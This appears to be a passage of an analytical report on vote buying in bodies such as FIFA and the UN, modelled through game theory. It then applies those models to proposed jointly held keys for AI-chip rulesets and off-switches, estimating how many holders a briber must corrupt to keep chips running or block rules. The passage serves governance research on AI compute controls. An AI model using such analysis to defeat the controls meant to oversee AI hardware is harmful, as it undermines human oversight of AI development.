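### Whether reforms raised the cost

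FIFA adopted its first written code of ethics in October 2004, five months after the vote for South Africa. The code banned bribes, but Warner still received the $10 million in 2008 and, if prosecutors are right, another $5 million after the code was revised in 2009. A ban does little to raise the smallest bribe an official will accept if he thinks he won't be caught.

The UN responded to the Ashe case in 2016 with a code of ethics for Presidents of the General Assembly, who must now disclose their finances. Disclosure makes it riskier to route payments through accounts like the one Ashe used, but the code applies only to Presidents, so it would have covered only one of the two diplomats Ng bribed.

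FIFA made a larger change by moving the choice of World Cup host from the executive committee to the full congress. The congress was due to choose the 2026 host in Moscow in June 2018, according to Courthouse News. A majority of the 209 associations is 105 votes, compared with 13 in the old committee, but bribing a majority would not necessarily cost more.

If each vote cost $1 million to $5 million, as alleged in 2010, 13 committee votes would have cost $13 million to $65 million. At $40,000 each, the amount in the envelopes, 105 congress votes would cost $4.2 million. Bribing the congress would cost more than the low estimate for the committee only if each delegate asked for more than about $124,000. Delegates might well ask for more, since the envelopes were for a different election and went only to Caribbean associations.

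The larger electorate probably makes bribery riskier, because any of 105 recipients could report it, as one did within hours in 2011. But a buyer can also openly offer associations money for pitches or training centres. FIFA itself spent $1.05 billion on development projects between 2011 and 2014, about $5 million per association, so such offers would not look unusual. The reform may therefore have led buyers to replace secret bribes with legal side payments, which are harder to prosecute even though they are easier to see.

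## What sets the price of a majority

In the cases so far, a vote has cost anything from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars.

| Case | Votes needed | Payer | Form of payment | Price per voter | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, aid | 9 of 15 and no veto | United States | Aid | $11–45 million a year in busy years (1996 dollars) | Good for payment, weak for changed votes |
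| Security Council, loans | 9 of 15 and no veto | United States and other large shareholders | IMF and World Bank loans, softer conditions | Unknown, but far less than the loan | Fairly good for payment, weak for changed votes |
| Whaling Commission | Half of those voting, or three quarters for binding rules | Japan | Aid | About $1.3 million a year for a small island | Good for payment, some for changed votes |
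| IAEA Board, 2005 | 12 of the 23 that voted | United States | Threat to a nuclear deal | No separate payment | Good for pressure, fairly good for one changed vote |
| Shipping vote, 2025 | 54 of the 106 that voted | United States | Threats | Close to zero | Good for threats, fairly good for changed votes |
| World Cup vote, 2004 | 13 of 24 | South Africa's bid, with FIFA's money | Cash | $3.3 million on average | Good for payment, weak for changed votes |
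| World Cup votes, 2010 | 12 of 22 | Backers of the winning bids | Cash | $1–5 million for Russia's bid | Allegations only |
| FIFA presidency, 2011 | More than 100 of about 200 | A candidate | Cash | $40,000 | Good for payment, none for changed votes |

These prices cover different numbers of votes. Kuziemko and Werker measured extra aid over a year, and the Security Council voted on about 36 proposals a year between 1946 and 2015. Spread evenly, $11 million to $45 million a year is $300,000 to $1.25 million per vote. The Whaling Commission held about ten votes a year, so a small island received about $130,000 for each. A buyer probably cares about only a few of these votes, so it pays more than the average for each one it wants.

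The table also shows what buyers paid, which may be more than the least the voters would have accepted. US aid may rise in busy years because governments are more reluctant to sell their votes on important questions, or because they know what their votes are worth to the United States and bargain for a share of that value. The theory below mostly gives the lowest price at which a buyer could succeed, and a buyer facing well-informed sellers would pay more.

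### The cheapest votes

If a buyer knows every voter's reservation price and can make each a separate offer, it buys the cheapest votes first. With the reservation prices in rising order, $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_n$, a majority under a k-of-n rule costs

$$P = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k$$

Suppose seven voters have reservation prices of 0, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. The cheapest four votes cost 80 in total, the cheapest five cost 180, and all seven cost 880. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the two most expensive voters have no effect on the price of a majority, even if they would not sell at any price. This is why Japan gained so much from bringing small, poor states into the International Whaling Commission.

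A buyer pays more if it doesn't know the lowest payment each member would accept. If it knew, it could buy five votes for 180 in total by paying each member its minimum. If it instead offers everyone the same amount, it must offer 100 to win five votes, and it pays 500. The United States likewise overpays on the Security Council if it rewards every loyal member, including those that would have voted its way for nothing.

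A voter's reservation price depends on what it loses by voting yes. Vardy and Morgan (2006), in *Corruption, Competition, and Contracts*, distinguish voters who care about their own vote from voters who care about the outcome. Most governments probably care about both. If voting yes costs a government $c$ whatever happens, the measure would cost it $L$ and its vote has a probability $\pi$ of being pivotal, its reservation price is

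$$r = c + \pi L$$

Suppose a government would lose $20 million if a measure passed and suffer $1 million worth of criticism at home for supporting it. Its vote should sell for $3 million if it has a 10 percent chance of deciding the outcome, but for only $1 million if the measure is certain to pass anyway. A buyer can therefore make votes cheaper by convincing each voter that the others have already agreed.

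### Paying extra for a pivotal vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how a buyer can win a vote for almost nothing by promising each voter a large payment if its vote is pivotal and a tiny one otherwise.

Suppose seven voters decide under a 5-of-7 rule, and each would lose 100 if the measure passed. A buyer making ordinary offers would have to pay five of them just over 100 each, say 101, for a total of 505. Instead, the buyer promises each of the seven voters 101 if their yes vote is pivotal and 1 if it is not. The table shows how one voter fares, depending on how the other six vote.

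| Yes votes among the other six | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −100 + 101 = 1 |
| 5 or 6 | −100 | −100 + 1 = −99 |

Voting yes always leaves a voter better off by 1, so all seven vote yes. The measure then has two more votes than it needs, so no single vote is pivotal and the buyer pays 7 in total. Each voter ends up with −99, but would have had 0 if all seven had refused.

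The buyer could save a little more by making only six offers. The seventh voter would vote no, but the measure would still pass with one vote to spare, and the buyer would pay 6. With only five offers, every yes vote would be pivotal and the buyer would owe 505.

A committee can thus be cheaper to bribe than a single person, who would want at least 100 to accept a loss of 100. The scheme would be worthwhile even to a buyer who valued the measure at only 8, though the voters together would lose 700. An earlier version of the paper, *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004), gives the example of a property developer who wants to build on land that three neighbours own together. The developer can get their approval for three pennies, although all three hate the plan.

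The scheme fails under a 7-of-7 rule. Voting yes is still each voter's best choice, but when all seven do, every vote is pivotal and the buyer owes each voter 101, or 707 in total. Dal Bó shows that the scheme works under any rule short of unanimity.

### Whether such offers would work in practice

Nobody has reported a bonus for pivotal votes in any of the cases above. The scheme depends on four assumptions: the voters care only about the outcome, the buyer can see how they voted, they trust the buyer's promises, and they cannot make binding agreements with one another.

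Yemen's no vote in 1990 does not fit the assumption that voters care only about the outcome. It could not have stopped the resolution authorizing force against Iraq, so a government that cared only about the outcome would have voted yes and kept its US aid. Yemen must have put a high value on not being seen to support the attack.

Dal Bó also considers voters who dislike the act of voting yes. Suppose that each of the seven voters loses 20 by voting yes, in addition to the 100 it loses if the measure passes. Ordinary offers to five voters would cost 605. The buyer could instead promise six voters 21 for a yes vote and another 100 if the vote is pivotal, and pay 126. The buyer would still have to compensate the voters for the act of voting yes, but not for the outcome.

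An official who sells his vote likewise risks prison whether or not that vote is pivotal. If each official wants at least $100,000 to cover that risk, buying six votes costs at least $600,000, even if none of the officials cares who wins.

A buyer can tell whether a vote was pivotal in the Security Council, the Whaling Commission and the International Maritime Organization, where votes are public, but not when FIFA officials choose a World Cup host by secret ballot.

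Trust is a greater obstacle. The buyer expects to pay 7, but would owe 505 if exactly five voters said yes. Each voter has to believe that the buyer has this money and would pay it. Dal Bó argues that a buyer that deals with one committee after another will keep its promises in order to protect its reputation. But a buyer that uses the scheme successfully makes only the small payments, so voters learn little from its record about whether it would make the large ones. Jack Warner waited almost four years for South Africa's money, even though that was an ordinary bribe with a definite price.

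The voters would all gain by agreeing to vote no, but each would do better still by breaking the agreement, so they need a way to enforce it. For example, if each voter had to pay the others a fine of 1,000 for voting yes, small bribes would be useless. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly enforce such agreements in legislatures. Governments can rarely fine one another, but a regional group could refuse to back a disloyal member's next bid for a Security Council seat.

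A committee could also protect itself by switching to unanimity when it suspects bribery. Dal Bó adds a secret vote on whether to switch, held before the public vote on the measure. If switching requires all seven votes, the buyer can prevent it by fully compensating one voter, for about 100. If any single voter can force the switch, the buyer has to compensate all seven, for about 700. But then any member could force unanimity and block the measure, so the committee would struggle to decide anything.

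### Small bribes for more voters than necessary

Even without offering a bonus for pivotal votes, a buyer can exploit voters' doubts about whether their votes matter. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a buyer that pays for each yes vote. The voters care only about the outcome, and none knows how much the measure would hurt the others. The buyer wants to be certain of winning, even if the voters respond to its offers in the way most likely to defeat the measure.

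In the simplest example, there are three voters, and a measure needs two votes to pass. Each voter's loss if it passes is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the buyer approaches only two voters, each knows that its vote will decide the outcome if the other accepts. A voter with a loss close to 1 then wants almost 1, so the buyer has to pay 2 in total.

If the buyer approaches all three, each voter is less likely to be pivotal. Suppose that voters accept when their loss is below some cutoff $v$. A particular voter is pivotal when exactly one of the other two accepts, which has a probability of $2v(1-v)$. A voter whose loss is exactly $v$ therefore expects to lose

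$$v \times 2v(1-v) = 2v^2(1-v)$$

by voting yes. This is greatest when $v = 2/3$, where it equals 8/27, or about 0.30. If the buyer offers slightly more, voters at every cutoff prefer to accept, so refusals unravel until all three vote yes. The total cost is 8/9, less than half the cost of buying two votes.

The saving is larger under a 5-of-7 rule. If losses range from 0 to 100, buying only five votes costs 500, while buying all seven costs about 159, or 23 each, according to Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formula. They show that the buyer should always bribe at least about 50% more voters than it needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. Under unanimity the saving disappears and the buyer pays 700.

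The scheme depends on voters not knowing one another's losses. If all three voters in the first example would lose 0.5, and everyone knew it, they could defeat offers of 0.25. One would accept, and the other two, each knowing that its vote was pivotal, would refuse. The buyer would then do better to pay two of them 0.5 each.

An earlier version, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, compares this strategy with the way the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa bribed jurors. According to a witness, Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. Any one of the twelve could prevent a conviction, so a juror who believed Hoffa had little reason to think refusing the bribe would matter.

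Legitimacy is one reason a government might seek more votes on the Security Council than it needs. The theory suggests another possible reason, which is that buying surplus votes may lower the price of each one.

### When a rival is also buying

A buyer facing a rival has reason to buy more votes than it needs in order to protect its majority. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, consider two buyers who make their offers in turn. The second buyer sees the first buyer's offers and gets the last chance to break up the resulting coalition.

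Suppose seven voters decide on a measure by simple majority and don't care whether it passes. The first buyer wants it to pass, and the rival is willing to spend up to $W$ to defeat it. If the first buyer pays only four voters, the rival needs to win back just one, so each of the four has to receive at least $W$. If the first buyer pays all seven, the rival must win back four and can offer them only $W/4$ each.

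| Votes bought | Votes the rival must win back | Payment to each voter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | $W$ | $4W$ |
| 5 | 2 | $W/2$ | $2.5W$ |
| 6 | 3 | $W/3$ | $2W$ |
| 7 | 4 | $W/4$ | $1.75W$ |

If the rival would spend $10 million, buying four votes costs $40 million and buying all seven costs $17.5 million. Going first is still a serious disadvantage, because the first buyer must spend 75 percent more than its rival would. The first buyer should not bid unless the measure is worth at least $17.5 million to it.

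Jeffrey Banks later found an error in one of the article's results on when different coalition sizes are cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder accepted his counterexample in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and showed that the result holds if the winning buyer does not bribe every member of its coalition. The correction does not affect the calculation above.

*Buying supermajorities in the lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2021) tested the theory with people playing the buyers. As predicted, those who moved first bought more votes than they needed. The theory predicted behaviour less well when both buyers made their offers at the same time, because neither could then respond to the other's offers.

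Few of the international cases have two active buyers. Japan seems to have faced no rival bids for whaling votes except the fake one in the 2010 newspaper sting. In the shipping vote, nobody has reported payments by supporters of the Net-Zero Framework.

Dal Bó finds that votes can stay cheap even when a second buyer could bid for them, as long as competing has some cost, however small. The second buyer may stay out because it expects a bidding war to wipe out its gains, and the first then pays little.

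The first buyer can also escape the disadvantage of moving first by making payments depend on the final count. *On the buyability of voting bodies* (Morgan and Várdy 2011) shows that contracts based on both a voter's own vote and the share of yes votes let the first buyer win for almost the price it would pay without a rival. Contracts based on a voter's own vote and whether the measure passes give it no such advantage. Publishing the exact count, rather than only whether the measure passed, may therefore help a sophisticated buyer.

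### Passing a measure and blocking one

A rule that makes a measure expensive to pass usually makes it cheap to block. The table shows the price of buying votes with ordinary offers, assuming each voter would lose 100 if the buyer got its way and so wants 101.

| Rule | Votes to pass | Price | Votes to block | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 404 | 4 | 404 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 505 | 3 | 303 |
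| 6-of-7 | 6 | 606 | 2 | 202 |
| 7-of-7 | 7 | 707 | 1 | 101 |

Bonuses for pivotal votes make the difference larger. Under a 7-of-7 rule, a buyer that wants a measure to pass must pay 707 even with such bonuses. A buyer that wants to block it can promise two voters 101 each for a pivotal no vote and 1 each for any other no vote. Both vote no, so neither vote is pivotal and the buyer pays 2 in total. Unanimity gives the best protection against bribes to pass a measure and the worst against bribes to block one.

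The same is true when two buyers compete. If the first buyer bribes everyone, passing a measure costs it

$$\frac{nW}{n-k+1}$$

and blocking one costs it $nW/k$. Under a 5-of-7 rule, these sums are about $2.33W$ and $1.4W$. Under a 7-of-7 rule, they are $7W$ and $W$.

Whether bribes to block a decision do more harm than bribes to pass one depends on what happens if the committee does nothing. Deadlock in the Whaling Commission suited those who wanted to keep the ban on commercial whaling. But when a body has to respond to an emergency, cheap blocking votes may be just as dangerous as a cheap majority.

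Consensus has much the same effect as unanimity, because any member can object. A single government can hold up a decision in exchange for a payment or a concession, as Cambodia may have done at ASEAN. Bodies that normally work by consensus but can vote if it fails, like the IAEA Board, limit this risk because the threat of a vote makes one member's objection worth less.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot prevents a buyer from rewarding particular votes, but the buyer can still promise to pay if it gets the result it wants. Dal Bó shows that such promises cost about as much as ordinary bribes. In the 5-of-7 example, the buyer promises five voters 101 each if the measure passes. Voting yes can then only help them, and the buyer pays 505. Secrecy raises the price from 7 to 505 if the buyer could otherwise have used bonuses for pivotal votes, but it doesn't raise the price if the buyer could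 only have made ordinary offers.

Secrecy can even lower the price if voters fear criticism for supporting the measure. Suppose that each of the seven voters loses 100 if the measure passes and another 50 if it votes yes publicly, and that a secret ballot eliminates the second loss.

| Ballot | Offer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Ordinary bribes to five voters | 755 |
| Public | Bonus for pivotal votes, promised to six voters | 306 |
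| Secret | Payment to five voters if the measure passes | 505 |

Secrecy saves the buyer 250 compared with ordinary bribes. Dippel suggested that secret ballots might have had this effect in the Whaling Commission.

Dal Bó concludes that secret voting makes sense in general elections, where voters answer to nobody, but that legislators should vote publicly if their constituents are well informed and can vote out corrupt representatives. The argument for public voting applies less well to diplomats, because citizens rarely follow votes in international bodies and cannot vote diplomats out.

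Morgan and Várdy find that a secret ballot is an effective defence against two competing buyers but much less effective against a single buyer. In an earlier version, *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies*, they treat a secret ballot as a rule that lets buyers pay only for outcomes. Since most of the documented cases involve a single buyer, their result suggests that secret ballots alone would have done little to prevent them.

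The FIFA cases support this. Warner received South Africa's money, and allegedly part of the money from Russia's backers, only after each country had won, so the buyers did not need to see his ballot. But he could have been paid even if other people's votes had secured the win.

### Larger committees

Under the simplest theory, a larger committee costs more to bribe. If every vote costs 101 and the required share of votes stays the same, moving from 5 of 7 votes to 50 of 70 raises the price from 505 to 5,050. But this assumes that new members are as expensive as the old ones and that each wants full compensation for the outcome.

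Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the price of a majority rises more slowly than the number of members, because a voter in a larger committee is less likely to be pivotal. With losses between 0 and 100, their formula gives a price of about 159 for the 5-of-7 committee and 525 for the 50-of-70 committee, or 3.3 times the price for ten times as many members. Each voter's bribe falls from 23 to less than 8.

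Size offers even less protection when a rival is also buying. If voters don't care about the outcome, a first buyer that bribes everyone pays $1.5W$ in a committee of three, $1.75W$ in a committee of seven and $1.97W$ in a committee of 71, where $W$ is the most the rival will spend. The price depends mainly on $W$ and never reaches $2W$, however large the committee is. Morgan and Várdy show that a larger body may be easier to buy than a smaller one when buyers compete, although it is harder to buy when they don't.

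These models leave out the risk of exposure, which may be the best argument for a large committee. If each person who receives a secret offer has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, a buyer that approaches 13 people, a majority of FIFA's old executive committee, has a 49 percent chance of exposure. The chance rises to 99.5 percent if the buyer approaches 105 people, a majority of the congress.

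The risk of exposure also makes it less attractive to bribe more voters than necessary. Approaching seven people instead of five raises the chance of exposure from 23 to 30 percent, and that added risk could easily outweigh the savings on bribes. Governments that give aid openly have much less to fear from exposure, so they can court as many voters as they like.

### Decisions that come up again

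A committee that can reverse its decisions is more expensive to control, because the buyer has to keep its majority. A buyer who needs five votes every year at 101 each, for example, pays 5,050 for ten years of control. FIFA made a single World Cup decision and never reopened it, so a buyer had to win only once. The 2025 shipping vote only delayed a decision on the Net-Zero Framework, so the framework's opponents had to campaign again the next year. Japan supported its whaling allies for decades.

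Repetition also makes deals easier to enforce. A government that takes the money but votes against the buyer's wishes loses later payments, and a buyer that doesn't pay will find it harder to buy votes next time. Voters can also use repetition against vote-buying, by punishing any member that sells its vote. Dal Bó notes that discussion alone cannot protect a committee from bonuses for pivotal votes, but that repeated dealings might.

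Repeated voting probably helps the buyer more when the members change often. Temporary members of the Security Council have little time to build trust or punish one another. The United States has a permanent seat, and each new member can see how it treated previous ones.

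## Jointly held keys for AI chips

Some researchers have proposed that governments share control of AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run AI models. The largest models need thousands of these chips, so a state that controlled the world's supply could decide how everyone else uses AI, and few governments would accept a rival in that position. Under the proposal, each chip would run only the computations its ruleset allows, and it would load a new ruleset only if enough key holders had signed it. Most key holders would be states, though companies might hold keys too.

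Signing a ruleset is a vote under a k-of-n rule, and anyone who wants different rules could try to buy signatures.

### How a chip counts signatures

A digital signature is a number that shows who approved a message. The signer computes it from the message and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to make one. Changing a single character of the message makes the signature invalid, so a signature copied from one ruleset to another won't work.

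With k-of-n signing, the chip can store the public keys of all n holders. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the chip checks the signatures attached to any new ruleset its owner installs and loads the ruleset only if at least five of the seven holders have signed. The chip contains no private keys, so taking it apart does not help anyone forge a holder's signature.

In the simplest kind of signature scheme, each holder adds a separate signature, so everyone can see who signed. In a threshold signature scheme, each holder has a share of one private key, and any five holders can jointly produce a single signature that doesn't reveal which five took part.

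When keyholders sign separately, a buyer can see who signed, as in a public vote. A threshold signature hides this from outsiders, much like a secret ballot, but the holders who sign together may know who took part, and one of them could tell the buyer.

Unlike an ambassador, a key holder could also sell the means of voting, because a buyer with a copy of the key could sign every later ruleset without paying again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends storing keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key and make it harder to copy. It also recommends keeping backups in several places, because losing every key would disable the chips permanently. Each backup is another copy that someone could steal or sell.

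### The design of Aarne and Petrie

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how states might vote on rulesets for AI chips. In the proposed design, a second processor monitors the AI chip and enforces the rules, and a secure enclosure protects the equipment from tampering. A rule might prevent anyone from training a model above a certain size unless it has passed safety tests.

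In the basic version, the key holders are major states or groups of states, and every one of them must sign a change to the rules. Aarne and Petrie chose unanimity so that new rules would reflect real international agreement about a danger, not one group's politics. But the holder most willing to take risks then decides how strict the rules can be. Adding holders also slows agreement. Small states could share a key as a bloc, which would give them a reason to join.

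Each ruleset expires after a set time, for example three months, measured by a clock in the device. If the owner has not installed a valid replacement by then, the chip locks down. Without a deadline, owners could avoid new rules by never installing them.

Expiry creates a new danger, because a single holder could refuse to sign any update and demand concessions to prevent a worldwide shutdown. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current ruleset. With seven holders, any four could keep the chips running.

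Extensions also allow cheating. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. If a majority had to sign, the state would need accomplices. Owners could also be required to prove which ruleset their chips are running, but a state could claim that its hidden chips had been lost in transit. A third remedy is to keep each private key in a device that cannot sign two conflicting updates, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

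A restrictive fallback ruleset would make expiry less damaging. The chips could still be used for small computations, and perhaps for most purposes other than AI research, instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take those uses away. But they expect such a ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

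### Votes for states and companies

Aarne and Petrie consider an alternative to unanimity, a k-of-n rule that gives some states more votes than others. Large multinational companies might also have enough bargaining power to obtain votes.

One concern about jointly held keys is that they would make collusion possible. A group with enough votes could slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state, or press a leading state to share its technology. If the members already wanted this, nobody would have to bribe them. But some governments might welcome a way to restrain a state that was becoming too powerful.

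Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand enough votes to block changes alone, which they put at n − k. The correct number is n − k + 1. Under a 5-of-7 rule, n − k is 2, but if two holders refuse, the other five can still change the rules. Blocking takes a third refusal, which leaves only four signatures. Under unanimity, n − k is zero, which would mean that a state with no votes could block a change.

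Giving several states a veto requires a voting threshold closer to unanimity. Suppose there are 100 votes and a change needs 67. A state then needs 34 votes to block a change alone, so at most two states can have a veto, since three would need 102 votes. For five states to have one, a change must need at least 81 votes. At exactly 81, each of the five needs 20 votes, which leaves none for companies or other states. At 91, each of the five needs only ten, which leaves 50 votes for the others, but any group with ten of those votes could also block a change.

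A controlling coalition might also be able to make its power permanent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates. If so, a buyer could pay five of seven holders once for an update that lowers the threshold to one signature, instead of buying a majority for each decision. Fixing the threshold and the public keys in the hardware would prevent this, but then no one could admit new holders or replace a stolen key.

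### Two holders against the third

Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority rule for extensions gives little protection when there are only three holders, because any two could refuse to extend the ruleset and make demands of the third. They add that some might see this as useful leverage, for example to obtain safer rules or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

The two holders would be threatening to stop their own chips as well, so the threat is most credible if they depend less on AI than the third holder does. The threat also becomes credible if they have secretly found a way around the restrictions on their own chips.

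A single key holder that had found a way around the rules could do serious harm without accomplices, by vetoing every change to the rules and remaining the only state free to ignore them. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make shared rulesets unacceptable to important states. They think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable. Under such an agreement, states prove what their chips have been doing but remain physically able to break the rules, so if one state cheats, the others can respond immediately.

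### How many holders a briber needs

Aarne and Petrie also discuss operating licences, which would let a government decide whether a particular chip may run. To prevent abuse, the system could accept a licence from any one of a group of major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused to license it.

The table shows how many holders a briber would need for each power if each holder has one vote, a majority can extend the old rules and any holder can license a chip.

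| Power | 3 holders, all must sign changes | 7 holders, all must sign changes | 7 holders, 5 must sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rules | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Block a change | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Extend the old rules | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Prevent an extension | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| License a chip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disable a chip by refusing a licence | 3 | 7 | 7 |

If changing the rules requires unanimity, a briber who wants to keep the current rules needs to bribe only one holder. The briber might not have to pay for extensions, because the other holders would probably extend the old rules to keep their own chips running. The old rules could therefore stay in force after they have become too weak, which is a serious problem if AI develops quickly or someone finds a flaw that needs urgent repair.

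Shutting down every chip can also take fewer holders than disabling one. With seven holders, a particular chip loses its licence only if all seven refuse. But any four can block both a new ruleset and an extension, and every chip then locks down when the old ruleset expires. Only a fallback ruleset would limit the damage.

### Petrie's off-switch

Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* controls whether a chip runs at all, not which computations it runs. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential operation. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip. The authorizer returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The licence adds to an allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its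 part of the chip.

The authorizer can therefore disable a chip by doing nothing. This works even on stolen chips that a thief keeps offline, where a signal to switch off would not reach them. An attacker would have to defeat most of the security blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

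Petrie leaves open who would authorize the chips, but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement. He also recommends requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys, so that stealing one key is not enough. If five of seven holders had to sign, any three could shut down the chips by withholding their signatures. Licences might last only days, so a shutdown would come much sooner than under a three-month ruleset. A buyer who wanted to run unauthorized chips would need five holders to keep signing new licences.

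### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI that far surpasses humans, has drafted a treaty to prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ operations. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement.

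The council's two members would make decisions and amend the agreement by consensus. This is a 2-of-2 rule, so someone would have to bribe both governments to change the rules but only one to block a change. Other countries could join the agreement and recommend amendments, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members. Inspections of suspected secret sites would also need consensus, so one bribed member could block them, although both governments would continue to gather their own intelligence.

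Individual officials would hold some powers. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse. The director-general of the agreement's technical body could also change the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either council member could veto it sooner.

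This emergency power is presumably for tightening the limits, but the draft does not say so. A corrupt director-general could do real damage in thirty days, which is long enough for 100,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed to perform about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, more than 100 times the limit. The bribe would still be risky, because the United States or China could notice the change and veto it within days.

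The draft relies mainly on inspectors but also allows for equipment that would let the council disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues mention two stronger options they left out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or new chips could need continuing approval from several parties.

The designs differ most in how easily someone could stop the chips:

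| Design | Holders needed to keep a chip running | Holders needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie's licence from any of seven states | 1 | 7 |
| Petrie's off-switch with a 5-of-7 rule | 5 | 3 |
| Remote shutdown by MIRI's two-member council | 1 | 2 |
| Mutual kill switches | 2 | 1 |

The trade-off between passing a measure and blocking one applies here too. Making it harder to bribe holders into keeping a dangerous chip running also makes it easier to bribe them into stopping a legitimate one.

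### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a system in which several states jointly control AI chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated joint cryptographic approval of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades. This approach has no prototype, and nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what would happen if one failed to respond. Aarne and Petrie's extensions are one possible answer to the second question. Ansari rates off-switches one grade higher, as plausible but still needing research and development.

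Some of the technology needed for jointly held keys already exists. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 chip checks the signature on its firmware, the basic software built into a device, when it starts. Petrie and Aarne explain that with this kind of check, only the manufacturer can sign the firmware. Nvidia therefore holds the only key to its chips' firmware, although the check does not restrict what customers compute. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware could require regular authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. This would be quicker than building new hardware, but easier to defeat with physical attacks.

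For new hardware, they estimate that chips with the guarantees would replace older ones in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work starts. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, that would be between 2030 and 2034. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no significant recent progress towards such mechanisms.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, has the much narrower aim of preventing chip smuggling. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according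 to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The act might not require changes to the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. None of these accounts mentions jointly held keys or a power to switch chips off.

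The chip industry has questioned whether even tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Soon afterwards Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. This makes the association's doubts less convincing, but tracking software for cooperative customers is much easier to build than a lock that can withstand attacks by a government.

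Nvidia has objected more strongly to kill switches. In August 2025 it argued publicly that they would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Requiring several signatures would answer part of this objection, because an attacker who stole one key could not disable the chips. It would not help if the attacker found a flaw in the lock that let them bypass the signatures. Ansari thinks the main obstacle is political, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign power could disable. Sharing that power among several states might make it more acceptable, but Ansari found that nobody had worked out such an arrangement in detail.

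## What bribing the key holders would cost

No state has ever held a key to the world's AI chips, so any estimate of what its signature would cost must rely on prices paid for other votes and can only be illustrative. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate, though one may exist. In the closest work on related dangers, Aarne and Petrie discuss key holders colluding against one state, and *The Closing Window* (2026) expects AI companies to lobby governments against restraint.

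The price depends on who holds the keys. Three imaginary bodies cover most of the possibilities:

- **Seven states**, three of them great powers, under a 5-of-7 rule.
- **Fifteen states**, most of them small, with rotating two-year seats and a 9-of-15 rule.
- **Seven named officials**, any five of whom can sign a new ruleset.

### Prices in 2026 dollars

The best evidence on what a state gets for a year of cooperation comes from the Security Council. Kuziemko and Werker's results suggest that a temporary member gained $11 million to $45 million a year from the United States in busy years, in 1996 dollars. That is about $23 million to $96 million in July 2026 dollars. The US consumer price index averaged about 157 in 1996, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 333.9 for July 2026.

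Small island states in the Whaling Commission received much less. They got $1.3 million a year, or about $2.5 million in today's money if the original figure is in dollars from around 2000.

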